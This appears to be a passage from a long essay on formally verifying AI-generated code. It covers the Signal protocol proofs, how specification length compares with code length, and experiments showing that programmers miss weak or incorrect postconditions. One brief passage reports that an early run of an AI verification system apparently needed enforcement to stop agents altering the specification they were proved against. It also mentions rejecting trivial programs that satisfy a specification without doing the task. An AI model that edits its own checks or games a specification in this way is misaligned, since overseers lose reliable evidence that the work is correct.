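The proofs are about the compiled program, in the machine language of 64-bit Arm processors, not its source code. Nobody has to trust the compiler, but the proofs depend on a formal description of the processor. Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 6.5 million lines of proof. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million of these deal with the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million with the individual machine instructions. (The summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* by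 Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), mentions "over three million lines", less than half the paper's figure.) The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which no proof checks, so people have to judge them.

The agents also flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine more closely. How well that review works depends on whether the agents picked the right parts, but the kernel checks the proofs regardless of what they flagged.

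DeepMind reports that the work took four weeks, which is short for a proof of this size but hard to translate into effort or money. *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol* (UA.News, 2026) says that the company has not disclosed the cost and that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the project. Most of the team's own effort went into the specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers' main lesson, that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

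They proved less than some headlines suggest. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the team verified a small command-line program linked with libsignal. It covers conversations between two people and leaves out key generation. Libnanews' *Signal* points out that the proofs also replace the low-level cryptography with contracts and assumptions. Sun and colleagues verified part of that lower layer, curve25519-dalek, in Verus, but against different contracts, so the two results don't automatically combine into a proof of the whole system.

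The team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the protocol it examined. To test whether the method could detect bugs, the team put two old ones back into the code. In both cases, the system proved that the altered program violated a security theorem, rather than just failing to find a proof. So the specifications are at least strong enough to rule out these two bugs. The test provides less evidence about bugs that nobody has thought of, which would be the main concern if a specification were missing a condition.

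### When the model also writes the code

Sun and colleagues and the DeepMind team both worked with human-written code that the models could not change. That code already did roughly what its users wanted. When the model also writes the code, it can produce any program that the specification allows, so a gap in the specification is more likely to matter.

*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for key-value stores, databases that save values under names and keep copies on several computers. The copies can briefly differ, so the specification has to state which differences a user may see. One specification, for example, requires that users always see their own earlier changes. An expert in verification and distributed systems helped write six of the seven specifications, and the seventh came from earlier published work. All seven are in Rocq,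 a proof assistant similar to Lean.

Their introductory example is a counter. Its specification has two statements: a new counter reads 0, and after an increment the counter reads one more than before. An AI model could write code that stores the count as a number, or as a list that gains an element with each increment. Rocq accepts either, since both satisfy the two statements.

The IDS system writes code and proof together in small steps. It can use a placeholder for an unfinished function or lemma while Rocq checks whether the rest fits together. This often reveals a bad design before the model has written all the code. If the proof gets stuck, another agent suggests extra lemmas or starts again with a different design.

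IDS produced verified programs for all seven specifications, at an average of 6.8 hours and $106 each. With the same prompt and budget, the coding agents Codex (with GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) each produced verified programs for two. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts took 9 to 12 months to write the proof for one such store.

The agents in IDS may not alter the specification. CryptoProver's early run suggests that such a rule needs enforcement. In IDS, a coordinating program also audits each completed proof for leftover assumptions, checks that the generated code offers the expected operations, and rejects trivial results, such as a store that avoids inconsistent answers by never answering. The specifications don't cover speed, so the coordinator measures how fast each candidate runs. The best candidate handled up to three times as many requests as a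 published verified store.

*MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does similar work in Lean. The system freezes the specification and the target theorems at the start. A coordinating agent can rewrite or delete any supporting lemma, even a proved one, but every new version must compile with the frozen statements intact. The agent that writes the code may edit only marked regions of the file.

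With each of four recent models, Maestro solved 75 or 76 of the 77 problems in ALGOVERI. Ordinary coding agents with the same models solved 69 to 71, so most of this success comes from the models rather than Maestro. GPT-5.3 Codex had scored 11.7% in Lean, though under tighter limits on repair. The ordinary agents also solved all 189 tasks in Verina.

If a proof fails, Maestro tries to find out whether the code is wrong. An agent can claim that a theorem is false, but the claim counts only if Lean accepts a proof of it, such as one showing that the program breaks its contract on a specific input. Maestro then sends this counterexample back to the agent that wrote the code.

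Li and colleagues give the example of push–relabel, an algorithm that calculates how much can flow through a network. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 both wrote the standard version, which passed all the tests. During the proof, an agent found a network on which the program violated the specification. Maestro returned the code for repair, and with Opus 5 it then proved that the corrected version met the specification.

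Li and colleagues present this as a bug that the tests missed, but it is at least as plausible that the specification was odd and the original code did what most users would have wanted. They mention that the specification treats a connection listed twice differently from the textbook definition, and that the standard algorithm is wrong only on networks with such connections. Maestro could not account for this possibility because it treats a fixed specification as correct and changes the code whenever the two disagree. A person who saw only the final proof would not learn of the disagreement, although Maestro keeps a record of every decision.

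## Is the specification shorter than the code?

Reading a specification instead of a program saves work only if there is less to understand. For sorting, the saving is large. In Dafny, the sorting contract takes two lines:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The first `ensures` line requires the output b to be sorted from smallest to largest. The second requires b and the input a to have equal multisets. A multiset records how often each number occurs and ignores the order, so b must be a rearrangement of a.

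The sorting specification needs both lines, one requiring the output to be in order and the other requiring it to contain the same integers as the input, including duplicates. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely programmers can tell a model what they want, includes a sorting test that checks only the order, so a routine that always returned an empty list would pass. Together, the two lines allow exactly one output for every input, because a given collection of integers can be put in order in only one way.

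A simple sorting method takes about ten lines of code, but production routines are much longer. Timsort, which Java's standard library uses for lists of objects, takes several hundred. It finds stretches that are already in order, merges them, and uses a different method for short lists. None of this is in the contract, which only relates the output to the input, so an engineer can optimise the code without lengthening the contract.

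Comparing two lines with several hundred is a little unfair, because Timsort does more than this contract requires. It is also stable, which means that objects that count as equal keep their original order. Someone who sorts emails by date and then by sender relies on this to keep each sender's emails in date order. For records with a numeric key, the first line of the contract would compare keys, and the second could become:

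```
  ensures forall k :: WithKey(b, k) == WithKey(a, k)
```

Here `WithKey(s, k)` is the list of all records in s with key k, in the order they appear in s. This line also guarantees that b is a rearrangement of a, so it can replace the line about multisets. But Dafny has no built-in `WithKey`, and defining it takes about five more lines. The reader now has around seven lines to understand, which is still a small fraction of the code.

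### When the requirement is a list of cases

Many programs have no short relation that covers every input. Suppose a tax is 10% of income up to 10,000 and 30% of anything above that. The contract needs one formula for incomes up to 10,000 and another for higher incomes, and the code is the same two formulas joined by an `if`. Each additional tax band or exemption adds a case to both. The proof can catch a mistake in the code, but the reviewer has as much to read in the contract as in the code.

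Much business software consists of rules for things like discounts, holiday entitlements and who may approve a payment. Similarly, the requirements for a user interface list what each button does on each screen. Some things users want, such as a clear layout, have no obvious formal statement.

A contract can be longer than the code. A program can update a database with one command, but its contract has to define what the database contains before and after. *The Specification Spectrum* calls this general problem "specification inversion" and argues that the formal specification of a "chaotic, real-world application" is often longer and harder to write than the application. The essay gives no measurements, so it is unclear how often this happens.

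People can always shorten a specification by requiring less. One line could require that nobody with a higher income keeps less after tax than someone with a lower income. It would catch the serious mistake of applying the 30% rate to the whole income as soon as it passes 10,000. But it leaves out most of the requirement, so a program that charged everyone nothing would also satisfy it.

### Is a detailed specification already a program?

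Some programmers think that every sufficiently precise specification has this problem. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gabriella Gonzalez argues that a document precise enough to reliably generate a working program has to become code, or something very like it. Her example is Symphony, a tool for managing coding agents, which OpenAI presents as generated from a specification. The specification lists database fields, gives the exact formula for the delay before a retry, and contains whole procedures in pseudocode.

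Symphony's specification is about a sixth as long as the implementation that comes with it, and it still wasn't precise enough. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell from the specification. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on a test task to create an empty repository.

The Phoenix Architecture's *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (2026) describes her argument as partly economic. If writing a precise specification takes the same intellectual work as programming, people still have to do the hard part.

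*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* argues against the slogan on the grounds that a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, and code is one member of that set. Suppose a manager wants a text box on a website that converts miles to kilometres. That description leaves many details open, including whether one mile should count as 1.6 or 1.609 kilometres. If the manager would accept any reasonable program that fits the description, the specification is sufficient without settling those details.

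This reply is less convincing when the user cares about every detail of the result. The sorting contract is a stronger counterexample, because it determines the output for every input without containing a practical method for computing it. The obvious way to run it directly is to try rearrangements until one is in order, but 20 different numbers have more than two quintillion rearrangements. The objection holds for the tax rules, where the natural statement of the requirement is already a method for calculating the answer.

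Bursuc and colleagues found the same overlap in their benchmark, where some contracts contain definitions that a model can copy into its code. To make copying harder, they marked such definitions in Dafny and Verus as "ghost" functions, which the verifier can use but the running program cannot. They still expect contracts to reveal some of the implementation, and they leave it to specification writers to avoid this.

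The Symphony experiment is weaker evidence about formal specifications than about prose. It was one attempt, and no verifier compared the result with the document. Gonzalez also mentions that most implementations of YAML, a common data format, don't fully conform to its specification, even though the specification is detailed and there is an official test suite. If the specification were formal, a verifier could in principle reject those implementations. But a verifier wouldn't resolve her economic point, because someone would still have to decide what the program should do in each case.

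### Counting everything the reader must understand

A reader may have to understand much more than a contract's own lines. One task in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark is to add two binary numbers, stored as lists of zeros and ones. The main postcondition is easy to read. It requires the value of the result to equal the sum of the values of the inputs. But the contract also has to define the function "value", which is 0 for an empty list and, for any other list, the first digit plus twice the value of the rest.

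A contract for adding numbers stored as lists of binary digits needs a definition of the number each list stands for. Here the first digit is the units digit, so the list [0, 1] stands for 2, whereas 01 in ordinary binary notation stands for 1. The postcondition would look the same under either convention, so the reader has to check the definition to find out which one applies. A second definition specifies which lists are valid. In Lean, the two definitions take about six lines, more than the contract itself. An addition routine with carrying would not be much longer than the contract and definitions together.

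By the same count, a larger system's specification can look much shorter than its code. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, describes compilers as complicated programs with a simple specification: if compilation succeeds, the generated code should behave as the meaning of the source program prescribes. Leroy led the development of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of roughly this statement. The specification seems to fit in a sentence, but it depends on formal definitions of what every program in the source language does and what the machine's instructions do.

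The line counts published for CompCert in 2009 allow an estimate of how much this adds. They cover the back end, which translates a simple language called Cminor into code for PowerPC processors.

| What the reader must understand | Lines |
|---|---|
| What Cminor programs do | 563 |
| What PowerPC instructions do | 520 |
| Definitions shared by the languages | 233 |
| How numbers and memory work | 850 |
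| Total | 2,166 |

The rest of the back end's code has about 5,500 lines, so the reader's share is about two-fifths as long. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the published counts group some supporting definitions with the lemmas. The reader can skip another 2,524 lines, which define the six intermediate languages the compiler uses between Cminor and PowerPC. These languages don't appear in the final theorem, just as the helper `Larger` doesn't appear in the contract of `Maximum`.

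By this count, the specification is longer relative to the code for a single program than for a collection, because people can reuse a checked description of a processor for other programs that run on it. A tax calculator's list of rules, however, is useful only for that calculator.

### Specification, code and proof in real projects

The figures for the operating-system kernel seL4 are similar. In 2009 its top-level specification had 4,900 lines, a little over half as many as its C code. But the two are written in different languages. Translated into the specification's language, the C code came to about 15,000 lines, about three times as many as the specification.

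*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) gives a combined total for specification and proof in an AI-assisted project. The team verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, and some experimental additions. Agents wrote most of the proofs. The table also includes Google DeepMind's work on Signal, with the figures that Libnanews reports.

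| Project | Lines of specification | Lines of code | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 4,900 | 8,700 | 200,000 |
| CompCert back end (2009) | 3,700 | 6,400 | 24,500 |
| SymCrypt (2026) | counted with the proof | 16,700 | 237,000 |
| AlphaProof Code on Signal (2026) | 26,000 | compiled program | 6.5 million |

The CompCert row counts the definitions of all its languages as specification, including the ones a reader can skip. The Signal row includes the description of the processor. The seL4 proof figure includes general-purpose libraries, and CompCert's includes lemma statements. These differences make precise comparisons between the rows unreliable, but they are too small to hide the main pattern, which is that proofs are far longer than anything else. For each line of code, CompCert has about 4 lines of proof, seL4 has 23, and SymCrypt has about 14 lines of specification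 and proof combined.

The length of the specifications is what matters for review. Those for seL4 and CompCert are shorter than the code by a factor of two or three, compared with a hundred or more for sorting. The AI-assisted projects do not show that this ratio has improved. The 26,000 lines of specification for Signal are about 250 times shorter than the proofs that depend on them, but more than five times as long as seL4's specification.

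Benchmarks offer less guidance because their tasks are small. Bursuc and colleagues compared the length of each solution with the length of its specification. Models failed more often when the solution was long relative to the specification, much as they did when the solution was long overall. So models seem to struggle more with the tasks where reading the specification instead of the code saves the most reading. The measure is imperfect because solutions in Dafny and Verus also contain parts of the proof.

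### Fewer lines can be harder to read

A specification is much shorter than the code when a short relation describes the result of a complicated method, moderately shorter for systems such as seL4, and often no shorter for lists of rules. But a line of specification may take more effort than a line of code, and *The Specification Spectrum* argues that it probably takes more thought to write.

The records of seL4 provide some evidence that a specification is quicker to write per line than code. The specification took about 4 person-months, while the C code took about 2.2 person-years, including the prototype that its programmers worked from. But the time spent on the prototype includes much of the design work, and the first stage of the proof later led to some 300 changes in the specification. Writing time is also a poor measure of how hard the result is to read.

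A contract can help even when it is no shorter than the code. Ho and colleagues give the example of a small function that calculates the remainder after dividing a number by 3,329. To avoid a slow division, the function multiplies the number by 1,290,168, discards the last 32 binary digits, multiplies by 3,329 and subtracts the result from the original number. The code takes two lines, and so does the contract, which requires the input to be less than twice 3,329 and the output to be the remainder. A reader of the contract doesn't have to work out why 1,290,168 is the right number.

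In other cases, the shorter specification is harder to check. SymCrypt uses the number-theoretic transform to multiply polynomials quickly. A mathematician could specify the transform in a few words as a particular ring isomorphism, a one-to-one mapping that preserves addition and multiplication. Ho and colleagues instead copied the three nested loops from the official standard into Lean, almost line by line, and proved the mathematical property separately. They keep the standard's loops even where a shorter equivalent exists, so that reviewers can compare the specification with the standard without knowing the algebra.

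## Can people tell a right specification from a wrong one?

A reviewer who reads the contract instead of the code has to notice when the contract is wrong. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers do this. About two-thirds of them were professional developers.

The postconditions in the experiment were Python assertions, which stop a running program if their condition is false. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them for 26 short functions, with one correct and one incorrect postcondition per function. Each participant worked through ten examples, each showing a function, its description in English, one postcondition and, in most cases, a comment explaining the postcondition. Participants assumed that the code was right and judged whether the postcondition described it correctly.

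Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to study comments and did not expect the gap in accuracy, so their analysis of it is exploratory, but the gap is too large to put down to chance.

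The participants accepted 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they weren't just guessing, but they still missed about half of the errors. If one in ten contracts is wrong and reviewers perform at these rates, about 7% of the contracts they approve will still be wrong, and they will have rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

Participants also took longer to reject an incorrect postcondition than to accept one, averaging 123 seconds compared with 97.

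### The function `common`

The gap was widest for a function named `common`, which returns the elements that two lists share, in order and without duplicates. Here are its two postconditions with shorter names, where a and b are the lists and r is the result:

```
correct:    all(x in a and x in b for x in r) and r == sorted(set(r))
incorrect:  r == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and r.count(x) == 1])
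```

The correct specification requires every element of r to be in both lists. It also requires r to be sorted and to have no duplicates, because `set` removes them.

The incorrect assertion builds its own list of shared elements and compares it with r. It goes through a and keeps each x that is also in b and occurs exactly once in r. This does not remove duplicates that come from a, although the last condition looks like a check for duplicates. If a is [1, 1, 2] and b is [1, 4], the right result is [1], but the expression produces [1, 1], so the assertion rejects the right result.

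Of the readers who saw the correct postcondition, 92% accepted it. Of those who saw the incorrect one, only 10% rejected it. (On average about 14 people judged each postcondition, so the percentages for a single function are rough.)

In testing, this mistake would make a correct program stop with an error, which someone would probably notice. The mistake is more dangerous when the postcondition is a contract that a model writes code to satisfy. For the two lists above, only the empty list satisfies the incorrect postcondition, because any result containing 1 would have to contain it both once and twice. A program could therefore pass verification by returning the empty list, which is the wrong answer.

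Kaufman and colleagues called a postcondition correct if it never rejects a right result, so a correct postcondition is sound but may not be complete. The one for `common` accepts the empty list for any inputs, so a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The 92% answered the experiment's question correctly, but as reviewers of AI-written code they would have approved a weak contract.

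The participants also rated how completely each postcondition described its function. For the correct postconditions, these ratings rose with the share of planted bugs each one could detect. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that developers understand completeness intuitively, but the correlation was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect.

### Explanations and experience

Kleppmann and De Moura both suggested that AI could help by translating contracts into ordinary language. The comments in the experiment served much the same purpose, but they did not help overall. Even comments that matched the postcondition exactly produced no significant improvement over no comment, although people spent longer on the examples that had them.

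Incomplete comments may do harm. For the correct postcondition of `common`, the incomplete comment mentioned that the elements are in both lists and in order, but not that they are unique. Participants who saw incomplete comments judged 54.3% of the postconditions correctly, compared with 62.7% for those who saw no comment. They were also more confident, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. The statistical evidence is stronger for the rise in confidence than for the loss of accuracy, which was significant only in comparison with exact comments, and only narrowly. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the incomplete comments, and newer models would probably write fewer, but that wouldn't explain why the exact comments failed to help.

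Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions made people more accurate. They did not recruit verification specialists as a separate group, so the study provides little evidence about people who work with formal contracts every day.

### How readers look for mistakes

Ten other programmers judged five of the functions while thinking aloud. Many went through the requirements in the description one at a time, looking for a matching clause in the postcondition. This method works well when a clause is missing; one programmer immediately noticed that a postcondition didn't require all the inputs to be integers. The method works badly for `common`, where each requirement seems to have a clause but one of the clauses computes the wrong thing.

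A concrete example such as [1, 1, 2] exposes this kind of mistake, but the programmers mostly used examples to confirm a suspicion. They judged a postcondition incorrect 29 times and gave a failing example in 18 of those cases. In 14 of the 18, they had already begun to doubt the postcondition for another reason. They relied on intuition in 12 of their 50 judgements, and 7 of the 12 were wrong.

The ten programmers got 39 of the 50 judgements right (78%). The participants in the main experiment averaged under 60% on the same five functions, so talking through a contract may help. Ten people are too few to be sure, and all of them had exact comments to read.

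Trust in AI output can't fully explain the mistakes. For the function `match_parens`, 82% of participants rejected the incorrect postcondition, but only 18% accepted the correct one. Most people thought both were wrong.

The form of a postcondition also seemed to matter. Participants did better on postconditions that checked types or arithmetic equalities. They did somewhat worse on implications and on statements about every element of a list, although those two differences were at the edge of statistical significance. The last line of the contract for `Maximum` combines these two forms, since it requires that if k is a position in the list, then the element there is at most m.

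### Would they have done better with the code?

The experiment doesn't show whether people judge postconditions better than code, because no group reviewed code. Programmers miss bugs in code too, and 49% could be better or worse than they would have done reading an incorrect implementation. A search found no study that compares the two kinds of review. A fair comparison would have to put the same misunderstanding into a contract and a program, then give each to a different group.

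Kaufman and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and others in which verified assertions improved people's understanding of a program. But an assertion can help people understand code even if they can't tell when an assertion is wrong.

The participants had an easier task in some ways than a reviewer of AI-written software. They could compare the postcondition with a written description and with code they knew was correct, and each function needed only one short assertion. Kaufman and colleagues expect people to do worse on larger programs, which is plausible but untested. On the other hand, the participants were answering an online survey for a $12 gift card. Someone responsible for a real system might take more care and could also run tests.

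### Earlier experiments with formal logic

People also tended to approve specifications in an earlier experiment that used a more mathematical notation. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge specifications in signal temporal logic, which describes what must be true at which times. The specifications constrained a team's movements in a game of capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it won the game. For example, a specification that required the team to avoid its opponents and reach the flag would be invalid if it didn't also require the team to bring the flag home, because a plan could satisfy it without winning.

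The participants chose between "valid" and two reasons why a specification might be invalid: no plan could satisfy it, or a plan could satisfy it and lose. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were right more often than not about the valid specifications, but usually wrong about the ones that allowed a losing plan, which are equivalent to contracts that are too weak.

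Participants in a study by Siu and colleagues were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers presented specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and found no significant difference between the formats. This agrees with the finding that comments did not help Python programmers.

Familiarity with formal methods helped slightly, but the participants who had it, only 13 of the 62, tended to be overconfident. The task was also unusual because it required people to imagine every possible plan on a map, so the 45% doesn't apply directly to software contracts.

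Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 research papers that called specifications of this kind interpretable. None of them had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

A summary of older studies suggests that practice matters more than training. Vinter and others found that computer scientists trained in Z, a notation for specifications, often fell back on everyday reasoning shortcuts. Years of experience with formal methods best predicted whether they interpreted a specification correctly, while short courses did not help. In a study by Bollin and others, students on a verification course recognised the symbols of Z 89% of the time, but correctly interpreted logical implications only 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time.

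*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman et al., 2022) studied how students and researchers understand linear temporal logic, a related notation. Participants made many mistakes when they translated English into formulas, and far fewer in the tasks that started from a formula. This result is more encouraging for a workflow in which a model writes the contract and a person reads it.

People can also give a correct answer while misunderstanding the logic. In this logic, "x until y" means that x stays true until y becomes true, and that y does eventually become true. Someone who writes "x until y, and eventually y" has written an equivalent, correct formula, but the extra words suggest that they think "until" allows y never to happen. They could then misread "x until y" in somebody else's specification.

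### What experienced Dafny users read

In *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people who had worked on substantial Dafny projects. Ten of them used code review. They generally skipped the proofs, because the verifier had already checked them, and concentrated on the specifications. One called review "the only time to check if the pre or post conditions are strong enough".

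The same developer looked for preconditions that a proof doesn't need. His example was a method that applies a percentage to a price. Its contract requires the price to be at least 0 and the percentage to lie between 0 and 100, and guarantees only that the result is at least 0. The proof of that guarantee doesn't need the upper limit of 100. So either the limit is unnecessary or, more likely, the postcondition is missing something, such as a guarantee that the result is no higher than the original price.

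This trick is useful because the reader can notice that something is wrong without first thinking of the missing condition. It doesn't make the contract complete, though, because a method that always returned 0 would satisfy the contract even with the extra promise.

Three of the interviewees described their reviews as quite large, although verification should in principle leave reviewers with less to read. A single change could affect the specification, the verified code and the code that Dafny generates in a language like Java or Go. One complained of having "three times more things to check than a usual change". Proof hints mixed in with the code also made methods longer and harder to follow.

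Several developers read the generated code because they didn't trust Dafny's translation, which no proof covers. Mugnier and colleagues noticed that people with a background in formal methods focused on the specification, while experienced software engineers who had learned verification later focused on the code that would run.

Part of this burden comes from Dafny. Verus checks Rust programs directly, so there is no translated version to review, and a tool could hide the proof hints from readers. The specification itself is still hard to check. One developer warned that a specification closely resembling the implementation is no less likely to contain a bug.

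The interviews show what experienced people do, but not how many mistakes they catch. The interviewees didn't rely on reading alone, and several ran their verified code alongside an existing system to compare the answers. One team had already tested its verified code extensively with generated inputs, but months of comparison on real data then revealed seven or eight further differences.

### Ratings and error counts

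Developers of tools that write specifications often ask people to rate the results. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for a tool that writes contracts for existing C programs. They showed 17 graduate students 14 functions, each with five specifications: one from SpecSyn, three from competing tools and a human-written reference. The students had training in the notation and did not know where each specification came from. They rated each specification from 1 to 5 on how well it helped them understand the program and how well it captured the intended functionality.

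The table compares the second rating with a mechanical measure of strength, the share of the reference specification that a tool's output covers. Ma and colleagues calculated this coverage for all 50 programs in their benchmark. The coverage figures are for GPT-5.

| Source of the specification | Average rating for capturing the intended functionality | Share of the reference covered |
|---|---|---|
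| Human-written reference | 3.95 | 100% by definition |
| SpecSyn | 4.07 | 76% |
| SpecGen | 3.92 | 60% |
| Preguss | 2.93 | 31% |
| AutoSpec | 1.62 | 16% |

The students clearly recognised the weakest specifications, but a high rating is poor evidence that nothing is missing from a specification. They rated SpecGen's output about as highly as the reference, even though SpecGen missed 40% of the reference on the full benchmark. The two columns come from different samples, and SpecGen may have missed less in the students' sample, which included only functions that every tool could handle.

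Ma and colleagues take the ratings as a sign that the specifications are useful for human understanding, and they may be right. But a rating can't be checked against a right answer, and the confident mistakes in the other experiments show that people's impressions of quality can be far from the facts. Counting how many known errors a reader finds is a better test of review. People can do well on that test, at least with a checklist. Reviewers of the benchmark in *AuXSpec* (2026) found 12 of the 14 specification errors that came to light through review or attempted proofs.

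### A banking program whose code nobody read

In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) stopped reading AI-generated code. He wrote a specification for bank transfers in English and mathematics, and ChatGPT turned it into a Python simulation. ChatGPT also proved that a transfer never changes the total money in all the accounts. When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the program grew from 106 to 265 lines, but the statement about the total stayed the same and needed essentially the same proof.

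The statement stayed short partly because it requires little. A bank that ignored every transfer would also keep the total unchanged, and so would one that carried out scheduled transfers on the wrong day. The rest of the specification rules these out, but Farchi acknowledges that nobody proved the program met it. No verifier checked the code, and he judged it correct by looking at the output of his own simulations, so the case study can't show that it was safe to leave the code unread.

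ChatGPT later rewrote the specification in Z and left out the rule that users can transfer money only from accounts they own. The proof didn't reveal the omission, because the total stays the same whoever owns the money. Farchi noticed it when he reviewed the Z version, but he had written the original, which contained the rule, so he could compare the two.

He had no such help with a condition that was missing from the original. The specification requires the source account to lose the transferred amount and the target account to gain it, but it never requires the two accounts to be different. If someone transfers 30 from an account holding 100 to the same account, the new balance would have to be both 70 and 130. A program that reads both balances before updating either could leave the account with 130, which is 30 more than it should hold.

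The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the two accounts are different. The total stayed constant in all of Farchi's simulations, so the generated code probably either handled the same-account case sensibly or never encountered it. But ChatGPT didn't mention the problem when it listed the specification's ambiguities, and Farchi didn't find it in review.

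## How can code be verified and still be wrong?

When a reviewer misses a mistake in a contract, the verifier won't catch it either, because it compares the program only with the contract. Three sets of input-output pairs help show the problem: the pairs that the program produces (Produced), the pairs that the specification allows (Allowed), and the pairs that the user wants (Intended).

A proof establishes that Produced ⊆ Allowed, which means that every pair the program produces is one the specification allows. The user wants Produced ⊆ Intended. This follows if Allowed ⊆ Intended, meaning that the specification allows only intended pairs. If the specification also allows an unintended pair, the program may still be right, but the proof doesn't rule out the program producing that pair.

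In these terms, a specification is complete if Allowed ⊆ Intended and sound if Intended ⊆ Allowed. If it is both, the two sets are equal. (Usage varies. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, use the two words the other way round, and *VERINA* (2025), the paper behind the Verina benchmark, calls a weak postcondition "unsound".)

An unsound specification is often less dangerous. If a contract for finding the position of the largest element requires the first such position, it rejects some acceptable programs, but every program it accepts is correct. An unsound specification is dangerous when it rejects every right answer for some input, as the incorrect postcondition for `common` did, because any program that passes must then be wrong on that input.

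A specification doesn't restrict the output when the input violates the precondition, so Allowed contains every pair with such an input. Making the precondition stricter therefore enlarges Allowed, just as weakening the postcondition does. Input-output pairs leave out some things users care about, such as running time.

### Ten possible answers

Vempaty and colleagues give an example of a weak contract for a method that should return the maximum of a list. The postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0, so a method that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list [5, 3, 7], whose maximum is 7. The table compares this contract with others, using the notation of the `Maximum` method above and considering only the answers from 0 to 9.

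| Postcondition | Answers allowed for [5, 3, 7] | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| `m >= 0` | all ten | Return 0 |
| `m in s` | 3, 5, 7 | Return the first element |
| m is at least every element | 7, 8, 9 | Return the largest element plus 1 |
| The last two together | 7 | None |

The third row shows a realistic mistake. *SpecRL* (2026) introduces Dafny with a method `Max` whose only postcondition is that the result is greater than or equal to every element. The code in the example does return the maximum, but returning the sum would also satisfy the contract, since the array holds only natural numbers.

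Each clause of a postcondition rules out some answers, and an answer must satisfy every clause to be allowed. The second and third rows each allow three answers, and only 7 appears in both. If a clause is missing, the wrong answers that only it would have ruled out are still allowed.

### How specifications go wrong

The weakest contract has no postcondition. If someone deletes both `ensures` lines from `Maximum`, Dafny accepts the body `m := 0;`. It still proves that the method halts and never reads outside the list, so "verified" is accurate, but Dafny no longer checks that `m` is the maximum.

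A vacuous postcondition has the same effect and can be harder to spot. Few reviewers would miss that `m in s || m !in s` is true of any number. But `|s| == 0 ==> m == 0` looks like a sensible rule for empty lists. If the precondition already excludes empty lists, the rule never applies, so any program meets it.

An unsatisfiable precondition lets any program pass verification, whatever the postcondition. Someone who means to limit the list to fewer than 1,000 elements might type `requires 0 < |s| < 1`. No list has a length between 0 and 1, so the method never has to satisfy its postcondition. Verified callers would fail, as `Maximum` did when its helper had such a precondition. But unverified code often calls a verified program's outermost method, and the mistake would go unnoticed there.

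These extreme cases seem to be uncommon. Wang and colleagues had language models write Verus contracts and proofs for 762 short functions, in 18 combinations of model, prompt and workflow. Verus accepted 7,081 of the results they could evaluate. Of these, 104 (about 1.5%) had a postcondition that was provably always true or a precondition that was provably impossible to satisfy.

More often, a contract is useful but omits a condition. One function in the benchmark returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. A model's contract required the result to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection, so for {[1, 2], [3]} it allows [9].

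Sometimes the contract omits an edge case. *VERINA* describes a contract by the model o4-mini that required a result to be non-empty and to contain valid digits but didn't forbid leading zeros, so 007 would pass. In another example, a model's postcondition didn't handle the input 0. It rejected the right answer for a test case and accepted a wrong one, so it was neither sound nor complete.

A contract can also mention every requirement and encode one of them wrongly. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, discusses a contract that GPT-4 wrote for a method that finds the elements two arrays share:

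```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

This contract has the same gap as the sound postcondition for `common`. It doesn't require every shared element to be in the result, so the empty list always passes. Replacing `==>` with `<==>`, which means "if and only if", fixes it. The researchers who published the contract had reviewed it by hand and labelled it strong. Lahiri found the same kind of gap in a contract for the maximum difference between two elements of a list. That contract required only that no difference exceed the result, so a method could return a billion for any list of small numbers and still pass.

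Sometimes the contract precisely describes the wrong task. "Remove duplicates" can mean keeping one copy of each number, which turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4]. It can also mean removing every number that occurs more than once, which leaves [1, 3, 4]. The second meaning was the intended one in the benchmark problem, but GPT-4 wrote a contract for the first. As Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization*, only the user can settle which specification is right. The user may not have decided what belongs in Intended until someone asks.

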